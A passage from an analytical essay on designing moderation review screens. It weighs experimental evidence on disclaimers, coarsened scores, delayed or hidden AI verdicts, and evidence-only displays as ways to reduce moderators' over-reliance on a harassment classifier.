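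The direction of the error matters for moderation because a harassment flag is a harsh verdict. If moderators behave like these teachers, an "AI-generated" label will not make them more critical of a wrongful flag and may do slight harm. One grading exercise with a checklist is weak evidence about moderators, but neither half of the experiment showed that the label made teachers reliably more careful.

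People who are already sceptical of AI may be better reviewers, even if a label doesn't make anyone sceptical. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that attitudes to AI predicted how well people caught its errors more strongly than demographic differences or anything else they measured, and that sceptics were more accurate. The Greek teachers were, on average, mildly against letting AI grade students, yet many left its harsh grade partly in place. The two findings are compatible because Beck and colleagues compared people with each other, while the teachers' figure is a group average. But a platform can't create the scepticism some reviewers already have by adding a line of text.

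Beck and colleagues also found that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type the corrected value. This problem is simpler to fix. If accepting the AI's "harassment" verdict takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, the platform's form discourages the checking that its warning is meant to encourage.

### Can a disclaimer create overconfidence?

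A more serious objection is that a disclaimer could increase trust in the AI. A reader may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and conclude that the system is otherwise reliable. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that this happens, based on a survey in which 52 people rated short passages of advice about money, health and AI. The passages had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top.

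The survey can't show that disclaimers made participants overconfident, meaning more confident than their accuracy justified. Participants rated how much they trusted each passage and how likely it was to be correct, but they made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong, so their accuracy is unknown. The evidence that disclaimers raised trust consists of written comments, such as one from a respondent who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

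One of the survey's questions also appears not to have worked. Todkar asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. Those who saw a bold disclaimer gave an average of 3.40, but those who saw no disclaimer gave 3.12, and their ratings could not have measured its influence. The differences between placements were not statistically significant.

The idea is plausible, and the respondent's comment shows that at least one person reads disclaimers this way. In the law-school problems, however, people followed bad advice less often, if anything, when it came with a disclaimer, which is some evidence against the idea. A proper test would compare how many mistakes people make when they have to act on the same verdicts with and without a caveat.

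### How long a caveat keeps working

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, and a disclaimer that is always shown encourages it. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 100 posts and is right about 90 of them. If a caveat on every flag prompts the moderator to check the thread, 90 of those checks will find no error, and a moderator with a quota will soon stop checking. Bo and colleagues expect users to become habituated to their own disclaimer, and suggest that such a notice will work best for new users or in short sessions. They propose varying it, or showing it only where errors are especially common, but they tested neither idea.

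Todkar claims to see signs of habituation because a banner above the AI passages had no more reported influence than no disclaimer (averages of 3.11 and 3.12). But the survey did not compare people's first disclaimer with later ones, so the fall in attention over time is an assumption.

People can forget a warning they read only once, or become less cautious as the AI keeps being right. Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments tested roughly this by comparing people's errors on the first five pictures that the AI got wrong with their errors on the next five. Among the students, those who had read nothing about accuracy made more errors on the later pictures, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as before. In the 243-person experiment, errors rose on the later pictures in both AI groups, warned and unwarned. So the general warning did not reliably keep people as cautious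 as they started, even over 60 pictures in a task that took about 13 minutes. The specific figure may have stayed effective for longer, or the students may have been more attentive than people recruited online.

The evidence for both the general warning and the standing disclaimer comes from people who were seeing them for the first time and finished within about 15 minutes, whereas moderators work for hours at a time over many months. A platform could reasonably use either when it introduces a new classifier, but it has no good reason to rely on them in the second week. It could test whether the effect lasts by checking whether moderators who have read the caveat a thousand times still catch more wrong flags than moderators who have never seen it.

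Case-level flags and known-bias warnings are more likely to stay effective than a standing disclaimer, because they can appear only where mistakes are likely. Suppose 30 of the 100 flagged posts have replies, and eight of the classifier's ten mistakes are among those 30. The warning "this system has not seen the replies", shown only on those posts, would be worth acting on about one time in four, compared with one time in ten for the standing disclaimer. A moderator who opened those threads would find mistakes often enough to have a reason to keep looking. This argument rests on the arithmetic of false alarms, and an experiment could still prove it wrong. The warning must also remain true, so the platform would have to remove it once it had a classifier that reads replies.

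## Does it help to make the verdict vaguer, less prominent or later?

With a caveat, the moderator still sees a verdict such as "harassment, 91%" but is asked to discount it. A platform can also change how it displays the verdict, by making it vaguer, putting it behind a click, or holding it back until the moderator has answered. Unlike removing the verdict, all of these options keep the AI's help available on every post.

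### Two answers instead of one

A vaguer verdict should anchor reviewers less, because it doesn't give them a single answer to move towards. If the AI offers two answers, reviewers also have to compare them, which may bring to mind reasons against each.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had little confidence in its answer. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. Some people answered unaided, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the table, whether the model was right or wrong depends on the answer it gave most often in 20 attempts.

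| Questions | People alone | People shown two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 that the model got right | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| 76 that the model got wrong | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |
| All 122 | 28.4% correct | 38.3% correct | +9.9 points |

The display mainly helped people agree with the model on questions it had already answered correctly. The gain on the other questions could be due to chance. Overall, people were about as accurate as the model alone (37.7%), so an organisation would have gained very little by involving them.

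Xu and colleagues see over-reliance in these results. On the questions that the model got wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right less often when they did (22%) than when they rejected the suggestions (28.9%). But people chose whether to adopt a suggestion, so those who rejected them may have known more. Accuracy on these questions was also no lower than what people achieved alone, so there was no over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' stricter test.

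A bigger problem for anyone choosing a design is that no group saw only one answer. The experiment compared people who saw two answers with people who had no help, so it can't show that a second answer weakens the pull of the first. It may not, because when people passed over a correct suggestion on the reasoning and science questions, that suggestion was often the model's second answer. They may have anchored on whichever answer came first.

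The design would help little with the football post, because the moderator has only two choices and naming both would just repeat the labels on the buttons. It would make more sense in a queue where moderators decide which of a dozen policies a post breaks.

### Coarser scores

For a yes-or-no decision, the platform can instead make the score vaguer, showing "above 50%" rather than 91%. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 US loan specialists in October and November 2024. Each specialist made 50 decisions on simplified versions of real loan applications, ten under each of five displays. They earned a bonus for approving applicants who had repaid on time and refusing those who hadn't.

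| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 67.8% |
| The application and the AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82% of the time. Specialists were 4 points more accurate with the cut-off at 50 than with the full score, although the cut-off gave them less information. With the cut-offs at 30 and 70, they were about as accurate as with no AI.

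Less information helped because it made people follow the AI more. The AI had already used everything in the application, so the specialists had nothing useful to add, but they gave their own impressions too much weight. For example, a specialist who dislikes an application refuses the loan if shown the AI's score of 55, but is more likely to approve it if shown only "above 50", because that message also covers applicants who score 95. The results fit this account, as the coarse message had its largest advantage over the full score when the AI's score was between 34 and 66. In that range, 66.3% of decisions were correct with the coarse message and 57.8% with the full score.

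Coarsening the score is therefore a doubtful way to protect a reviewer's judgment. It hides the AI's uncertainty in the cases where the reviewer would have acted on it, which helps only if the reviewer knows nothing that the AI doesn't. A moderator who can open a thread that the classifier never reads may know more. On the football post, "above 50%" might influence the moderator a little less than "91%", because it also covers much weaker cases. But it would make those weaker cases look stronger than they are, and they are the posts on which the platform most needs the moderator's opinion.

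The 4-point advantage is also uncertain. It shrinks to 2.9 points when adjusted for the difficulty of each application. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two-thirds of the sample, the adjusted advantage is 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

A platform that does want a coarse score has to choose the cut-off carefully. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the score at which someone who saw nothing else would change their decision. For a moderation queue, that is:

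cut-off = cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of wrongly leaving a post up)

The loan specialists earned the same bonus for either kind of correct decision, so the cut-off was 50%. If a platform thinks removing a joke is three times as bad as leaving up a harassing post, its cut-off should be 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. With a 50% cut-off, it would nudge moderators to remove posts with a 60% chance of being harassment, which it should leave up given its own priorities.

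An explicit recommendation is coarser still, and may influence reviewers more than a score does. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation protecting judges' reputations if a defendant they had treated leniently was later arrested for violence. Moderators have a similar reason to prefer "recommended action: remove" to a score of 55%, which leaves the choice to them. If the decision turns out badly, they can point to the recommendation.

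### Verdicts on request

Putting the verdict behind a click could help because the moderator may form a view before clicking, and may not click at all on an easy post.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested showing an AI's suggestion on request and after two kinds of delay. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to click for it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. A further group had no AI. Each person tried two of the designs.

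| Display | Found the ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion on request, after a wait, or after the person's own answer | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Together, the three slower designs cut over-reliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse than those without AI on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must also have rejected more of the AI's good suggestions. Based on the averages in the table, accuracy on the meals that the AI got right was roughly 67% with the slower designs and 72% with immediate display.

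Requiring a click to see the verdict may help less than the pooled figures imply. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three slower designs, but so few people used each one that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. An on-request display is also the easiest of the three to get around. A moderator with a quota can learn to click as soon as the post loads, which turns it back into full display. A moderator who feels sure never clicks, and so gets no help on the posts where they are wrong.

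How much people benefited depended partly on how much they enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole task right 11% of the time with the slower designs and 2% with immediate display. For people low in it, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient, so the results don't show that the designs would help only moderators who enjoy mental effort.

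Explaining the verdict doesn't seem to be a substitute for making people think first. The participants who saw the AI's suggestions immediately also saw explanations, but they still followed most of its mistakes. In a later study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or students' results with an AI's help. Adding an explanation written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no significant effect on their accuracy.

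None of this is evidence for printing the verdict in small or grey type, because the on-request screen hid the suggestion completely until the person asked for it. With a faint label, a moderator can still read "harassment, 91%" before forming a view. People may overlook the label or take it less seriously, but a platform won't know whether this helps until it compares its moderators' mistakes under faint and normal labels.

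### Answering before the verdict appears

Independent-first review is the most demanding way to delay a verdict, because the reviewer has to commit to an answer as well as wait. On the football post, it would work like this:

1. The moderator opens the post and the thread. The software hides the label and score, and leaves the answer buttons blank.
2. The moderator records "leave up", a 40% chance of harassment, and a short reason: "the other captain laughed".
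3. The software locks this answer and then displays "harassment, 91%".
4. The moderator confirms or changes the decision, and gives a reason for any change.
5. The software stores both answers along with the verdict.

Without the lock, a moderator could change their first answer to match the AI's score. Recording that answer as a percentage helps because people find it hard to judge how wrong a verdict is when they start from it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people who monitored an algorithm's estimates adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and they adjusted the latter by less. A moderator who has already written 40% can easily see that an AI score of 91% is far from their own estimate.

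Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect AI support can sway people even when they are judging a defendant's guilt. Independent-first review, in which reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict, prevents the AI from influencing their first judgment, but it is less clear whether it improves their final one.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested delaying the AI's verdict with professionals doing a version of their own job. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The others recorded their own answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's, and could then revise their own.

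The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's conclusions agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed an answer when the AI's differed, and they rated the AI as less useful. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its conclusions from the start were only marginally more accurate than those who answered first, because they also followed its mistakes. The order mattered least for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists check those carefully either way.

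The experiment was small, with 19 people in two groups, and its answer form may have exaggerated how firmly people held to their first answers. The form set every finding to "no" in advance, and only about 7% of the findings were present, so many of the first answers may have been defaults that nobody touched. Leaving the buttons blank, as in step 1, avoids this problem.

Other experiments on order have produced weaker results. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier study of their own, with non-experts, that detected no anchoring and no difference in performance. In the later loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong showed the AI's signal before the application in a random 10% of cases and found no significant effect on decisions. But they compared approval rates, which could stay the same even if seeing the AI's signal first led people to approve more of the applicants it favoured and refuse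 more of those it didn't.

### The forensic version

Forensic scientists have a stricter form of independent-first review called linear sequential unmasking, which the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must record each change. This prevents the suspect's clear print from leading the examiner to find the same features in a smudged mark.

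Software that searches fingerprint databases returns a list of candidates ranked by match score. An examiner who sees the scores and ranks knows which candidate scored highest before comparing any prints. A laboratory can prevent this by hiding the scores and shuffling the list.

Moderation queues can reveal the verdict in the same way. If the platform sorts posts by score, a moderator who opens the football post near the top of the queue knows roughly what the classifier concluded, even with the label hidden. Shuffling the queue prevents this. The platform could also delay showing other material, so that the moderator judges the post and thread before seeing, for instance, that the captain's account has two earlier violations. This argument relies on an analogy with fingerprint examination, which may not fully hold, because an examiner can describe a mark without the suspect's print, but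 a moderator may need the account's history to understand the post at all.

### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

The main objection to independent-first review is that reviewers may still abandon a correct first answer when the AI verdict is wrong, or keep a wrong one when the verdict is correct. Both happen. The radiologists mostly kept their first answers, while the causal-inference analysts dropped their stated preferences in 60% of cases when the AI agent argued for the other option.

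The most obvious difference between these groups is that the analysts' agent gave arguments, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage and so had no new reason to reconsider a question they had settled. If this explains why the groups behaved differently, moderators who see only "91%" will behave more like the radiologists, and moderators who see a fluent paragraph about why the post is a threat will behave more like the analysts.

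How much harm either habit does depends on whether the moderator or the AI is usually right when they disagree. In the earlier example of 100 flagged posts, they disagreed on 24. The AI was right on 17 of these and the moderator on seven. The table shows what happens if the moderator then sees the verdict.

| What the moderator does about the 24 disagreements | Correct decisions | AI mistakes caught |
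|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 80 | 7 of 10 |
| Switches on 60%, whoever is right | 86 | about 3 of 10 |
| Always switches | 90 | none |
| Switches on 80% where the AI is right and 20% where it is wrong | about 92 | 5 or 6 of 10 |

Moderators who switch to the AI's verdict carelessly still become more accurate here, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements, but they miss most of the AI errors they would otherwise have caught. Only a moderator who can tell a good verdict from a bad one does better than the AI alone. Moderators can judge this to some extent from the thread, but not from the score.

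To avoid leaving the choice entirely to the moderator, the platform can send the 24 disagreements to a colleague who sees the post and thread but not the score or the first moderator's answer. The software should do this automatically, because moderators may not ask for a second opinion. The radiologists who answered first were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

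Storing both answers also lets the platform measure the AI's influence. Under full display, its records show only that the moderator removed the football post, not whether the moderator would have removed it without the score. With both answers, the platform can calculate the weight of advice for each post and see whether the score changed the decision.

Some moderators change their minds on a second look, regardless of the AI's verdict. To measure how often this happens, the platform can ask for a second answer on some posts without showing a verdict. If moderators reverse 12% of their decisions after a contrary verdict and 3% after a second look alone, the verdict accounts for about nine of the 12 percentage points.

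Even the corrected figure measures only how much the verdict influences people who have already committed to an answer. The radiologists' results suggest that the same verdict would sway them more if they saw it from the start. To measure that effect on its own moderators, a platform has to show the verdict immediately on a random share of posts and compare the final decisions with those on the other posts.

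## What happens to judgment when the verdict is removed?

If moderators never see the AI's score, it can't lead them to abandon a correct answer, as it still can when they answer first and see the score afterwards. But they also lose the AI's help on posts they would have misjudged, and they may infer something from the blank space on the screen.

Engineers often overlook this last possibility. To predict how well a system will do if it leaves some cases to people, they usually combine old records of human decisions with the AI's decisions. This assumes that people judge a case the AI has left to them just as they would without the AI. Two of the experiments below tested that assumption, and in both, people behaved differently.

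### Hard pictures, with and without a verdict

The closest direct comparison of showing and hiding a verdict is the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues. People judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the system leaves a picture to a person if its score falls between two thresholds. The researchers chose thresholds that would make the combined decisions of the AI and people as accurate as possible while sending people only about 1% of the pictures. The AI was right on 98% of the pictures it kept and 58% of those it passed on.

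The experiment used 80 of the pictures that the AI had passed on. Each of the 198 participants judged 20 of them under each of four displays. The table shows how often they were right.

| | No verdict | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two figures in the right-hand column are inferred from averages. For example, people were right 60.4% of the time across the two displays with a notice, so if they scored 61.9% with the notice alone, they must have scored about 59% with the notice and the verdict.

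The top row compares full display with silent removal. The bottom row roughly compares a caveat with selective removal. One display showed a message such as "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present", which gave people the AI's conclusion and a reason to doubt it on that picture. The other said only that the AI had deferred. Hiding the verdict raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points in both rows, and from 57.8% to 60.2% on average (p = 0.003). There was no sign that the benefit depended on whether people were told that the AI had deferred.

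The researchers picked the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which made its verdict unhelpful. Someone who knew this would have ignored the verdict. But when people saw it with no notice, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the pictures the AI got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

The loss was larger than the gain because the same pictures were difficult for both people and the AI. Without any message, people already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the pictures it got right, so a correct verdict could change few people's answers. They agreed with it on only 45% of the pictures it got wrong, so an incorrect verdict could mislead more people. A moderation team would have the same problem if sarcasm was difficult for both its moderators and its classifier.

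The notice protected people from wrong verdicts. On the half of the pictures that the AI got wrong, people who saw only the verdict were right 41.9% of the time, while people under the other three displays were right about half the time. But the notice also seems to have reduced the help people got from correct verdicts. People who saw both messages scored 59% overall, so if they scored about 50% on the pictures the AI got wrong, they scored about 67% on the pictures it got right, compared with about 71% for people who saw only the verdict. By the same arithmetic, people who saw only the notice scored about 73% on the pictures the AI got right, without being shown an answer. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the notice made people concentrate harder, since concentration should help most on pictures people can solve.

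The experiment may exaggerate the harm of a plain verdict. Each participant saw all four displays, and nobody told them the AI had deferred on every picture, so when a picture came with a verdict and no notice, they could reasonably assume the AI was confident about it. The participants were also amateurs. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same test and also did better with the notice, but they differed in how they responded to the other displays. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other data or other levels of expertise.

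### When a missing verdict looks like a negative one

Later work with professionals found a serious drawback to the notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians from nine US states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. The AI gave each cause a separate score from 0 to 100.

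Every clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. On the remaining six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's scores, and the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The table covers only the scores that the researchers chose to hide from the second group. Nearly all of those scores were wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
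|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when the scores were shown. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the 7-point fall in overall accuracy compared with no AI was not. The researchers didn't report a test of the 5-point difference between showing and hiding the scores.

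One explanation is that clinicians took the missing score to mean the patient didn't have the disease. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia. A clinician who reads the deferral as "nothing found" will treat the heart failure but not prescribe antibiotics. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making clinicians in this group confirm, before continuing, that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But people can pick the right answer on an instruction screen and still take a missing score as reassurance a few minutes later.

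The researchers also suggest that the visible scores brought some diseases to mind more easily than others. Both explanations depend on the clinician seeing only some of the scores. The Serengeti participants had only one question, so no other verdict could draw their attention. "The AI deferred" also didn't obviously favour either answer.

A moderation screen could easily recreate the clinicians' problem. Suppose a classifier checks each post against several policies, and the moderator sees "spam: 3%", "hate speech: 8%" and "harassment: the AI has left this to you". With two low scores and no score for harassment, the post looks harmless, which would be correct for the football post but not for a real threat. Moderators might be less likely to read a message such as "harassment: score too uncertain to show" as meaning no harassment, though the clinicians' experiment tested only one wording.

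The evidence that clinicians miss more when the AI defers is weaker than the treatment figures suggest. The researchers chose diagnosis as their main outcome before collecting data, and diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong scores and 62% when a deferral message replaced them. Clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses with the message and 39% without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference from those cases.

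Experience with similar tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, missed treatments were 13 points higher with the deferral message than without AI. Among the 78 who had, the increase was only 2 points. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two groups' increases could be due to chance.

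No deployed system could choose which verdicts to hide the way this experiment did. The researchers used each patient's true diagnosis to hide every wrong score, along with some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real system has to rely on something like its own confidence, which hides many more correct verdicts. The Serengeti AI, for example, was right on 58% of the pictures it passed on. A real system would also still show its confident mistakes, such as "harassment, 91%" on the football post. The experiment is a good test of how clinicians react to a missing score, but it probably makes selective removal look more accurate than it would be in a hospital.

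### Evidence without the conclusion

A platform can also hide the verdict but still show what the AI found. Jain and colleagues compared this with several fuller displays. Their AI splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and rates the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common rating as the verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that rating.

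The AI's output came in separate parts, so the researchers could show raters some parts and hide others. They tested nine versions, each on a different group, and a tenth group had no AI. The groups averaged 72 people. All raters could look things up online. Every version of the AI's output carried a warning that it might be misleading, so no group saw a verdict without a caveat. The table shows the share of correct ratings on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

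| What the rater saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is inferred from the others in its row. People who saw everything did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. Overall, they did only slightly better than people with no AI, and the difference could be due to chance. People who saw the quotations without the verdict gained 8 points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

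Quotations can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right passage but misread it. In the football case, the AI might retrieve the laughing reply and treat it as further mockery of a victim. A moderator who sees the reply without that label can recognise it as a friend enjoying the joke.

Search results without selected quotations made no reliable difference, so much of the benefit seems to have come from the AI picking out the useful passages. A verdict with a confidence score, which is what the football moderator sees, made people reliably worse on the sentences the AI got wrong (p = 0.042). A verdict on its own did not, but the two results are too close to show that the score caused the harm. Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This neither misled nor helped them, and they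 were right 64.9% of the time. They had about twice as much to read as any other group and may have given up on it.

The benefit of showing only the evidence is less certain than the harm of showing everything. The evidence-only display had a p-value of 0.023 compared with no AI, but it was the best of nine displays. If none of the nine had any effect, at least one would still have a p-value that low about one time in five.

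A later round of the same study also showed no reliable advantage from the quotations. By then, the raters had practised, and their accuracy on these sentences without AI had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. People who saw the full output, including the confidence score, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than people with no AI. Either the quotations mainly help beginners or the first result was partly luck. Moderators do the same task every day, so the later round is probably the better guide to how they would respond. It suggests that an evidence-only display would not reduce their accuracy but might not improve it, while the full output could reduce it.

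The same caution applies to the study's best result, in which 91.3% of the final ratings were correct. The AI decided the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of raters who saw quotations decided the rest. Accuracy was 89.3% when the raters had no quotations and 87.7% for the AI alone. But the raters who saw quotations included people with more practice. In the later round, where both groups were practised, accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them, so nearly all of the improvement over the AI alone came from sending people the sentences it was less confident about.

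Offering some raters a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. The bonus raised unassisted performance on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those without AI.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people will read evidence that is easy to reach. In its experiment, 208 people considered eight claims, each shown with the AI's verdict and certainty and two documents that opened with a click. The verdict was always on the screen, so the experiment did not test removing it. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies the paper cites, people followed links to outside websites only 10% to 28% of the time. A platform that wants its moderators to read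 the thread should therefore put it inside the review screen and not in another tab.

Explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the evidence. Among people who saw no explanation of the verdict, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The groups didn't reliably differ in how often they relied on the AI. Overall, people chose to use its verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Their other option was to "do more research", so they could decline a doubtful verdict without settling the question themselves. A moderator who has to either remove a post or leave it up might follow more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

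Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true or false. In three trial sessions, people often concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people use the AI, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A platform that wants independent judgments might do better with the original question. For example, it could ask moderators "Is this post harassment?" rather than "Is this label correct?" to direct their attention to the post instead of the AI. Three trial sessions are very weak evidence, but the question would be easy to change.

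### What hiding some verdicts does to the rest

Removing only some verdicts could also affect how reviewers treat the ones they still see. They might lose confidence in a system that often shows no verdict, or pay more attention when it does show one.

Clinicians kept their confidence and still benefited from the AI's good scores when they knew that others were hidden. On the scores that were mostly right, which everyone with the AI saw, they made correct treatment decisions 83% of the time if other scores were hidden and 81% if none were, compared with 76% without AI.

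Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, reported that how people respond when an AI withholds advice depends on how expert they think they are. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They answered each question, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. One group read that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to be useful. This group saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the middle four. The other group read that the AI would always give advice, and it did.

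On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to choose something other than their own answer. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's choice.

| Participants | Advice on every decision | Advice on some decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the non-experts could be due to chance, but the difference between how experts and non-experts responded to selective advice was statistically significant (p = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as initial confidence). The "experts" were simply participants who rated their own financial skills highly.

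Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. In their account, people who trust their own judgment tire of weighing it against someone else's, so a few decisions without advice give them a rest. People who are less confident find the decisions themselves tiring, so going without advice gives them no relief. In the group that always received advice, self-rated experts became less willing to accept it as the session went on, which fits this explanation.

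But the two groups differed in more than the amount of advice. Each question had two good answers. Where the selective group saw "No advice available", the other group was told to choose the alternative good answer, whatever they had picked. A confident person who had already chosen well would twice have been advised to choose something else, and could reasonably have started to discount the AI. The 15-point difference among self-rated experts may therefore come partly from irritating advice in one group. It may also come from the instructions, which told the selective group that the advice they received was likely to be useful. The experiment can't separate these causes from the effect of withholding advice.

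Accepting more advice was harmless in this experiment because the AI never recommended a bad option. A harassment classifier makes mistakes, some of them with high scores. Suppose a platform hides every label below 80%. An experienced moderator learns that labels now appear only with high scores, sees "harassment, 91%" on the football post, and takes it more seriously than when every post had a label. Hiding the low-scoring labels would protect the moderator's judgment on uncertain posts but make the moderator more likely to accept the classifier's high-scoring mistakes.

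### What a hidden verdict leaves behind

Even if a platform hides every label and shows no notice, a post's presence in a queue of flagged posts still suggests the verdict. If the queue contains only the 100 flagged posts from the earlier example, a moderator who knows what the queue is for can put the chance of harassment at 90% before reading a word, so hiding a score of 91% withholds almost no information. Moderators who weren't told the queue's purpose would soon notice that nine posts in ten break the rules.

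Mixing in unflagged posts helps only if there are enough of them. The chance that a random post in the queue is harassment is:

(harassing flagged posts + harassing unflagged posts) / all posts in the queue

Suppose 3% of unflagged posts are harassment. If the platform adds 85 unflagged posts to the 100 flagged ones, the chance that a post under review is harassment falls to about 50%, because roughly 93 of the 185 posts are harassment. Adding 300 lowers the chance to about 25%. Moderators have nearly twice as many posts to review in the first case and four times as many in the second, but the extra reviews would find harassing posts that the classifier missed: two or three among the 85, or about nine among the 300.

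Reviewers can infer much less from a queue of uncertain cases. Of the 1,297 test pictures that the Serengeti AI deferred to people, 603 contained animals, so knowing that the AI deferred tells a reviewer that the picture is probably difficult but almost nothing about the answer. The same would apply on a platform where software settles the clear posts and people review the rest, provided that those are split fairly evenly between violating and acceptable posts. Such a platform could hide its scores without adding unflagged posts to the queue. A platform that uses moderators to check its confident flags would need to add them, and those checks are where it most needs moderators' answers to be independent of the classifier's.

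Other parts of the screen can also reveal the verdict, such as a queue called "Harassment, urgent", a form with "remove" already selected, or a highlight on the words "you're finished". If labels are removed selectively, so that they appear only on posts scoring above 80%, moderators will learn that an unlabelled post scored lower, whether or not there is a notice. They may then treat it as harmless, much as the clinicians seem to have treated the diseases with no score.

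None of these experiments measured how strongly reviewers respond to the make-up of a queue. A moderator could infer the 90%, but a busy one may never think about it. A platform can measure how much its screen reveals about the hidden label by covering the text of some posts and asking moderators to guess the label from everything else. If they are usually right, moderators can still work out the verdict when the label is hidden.

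## When does hiding the verdict make decisions worse?

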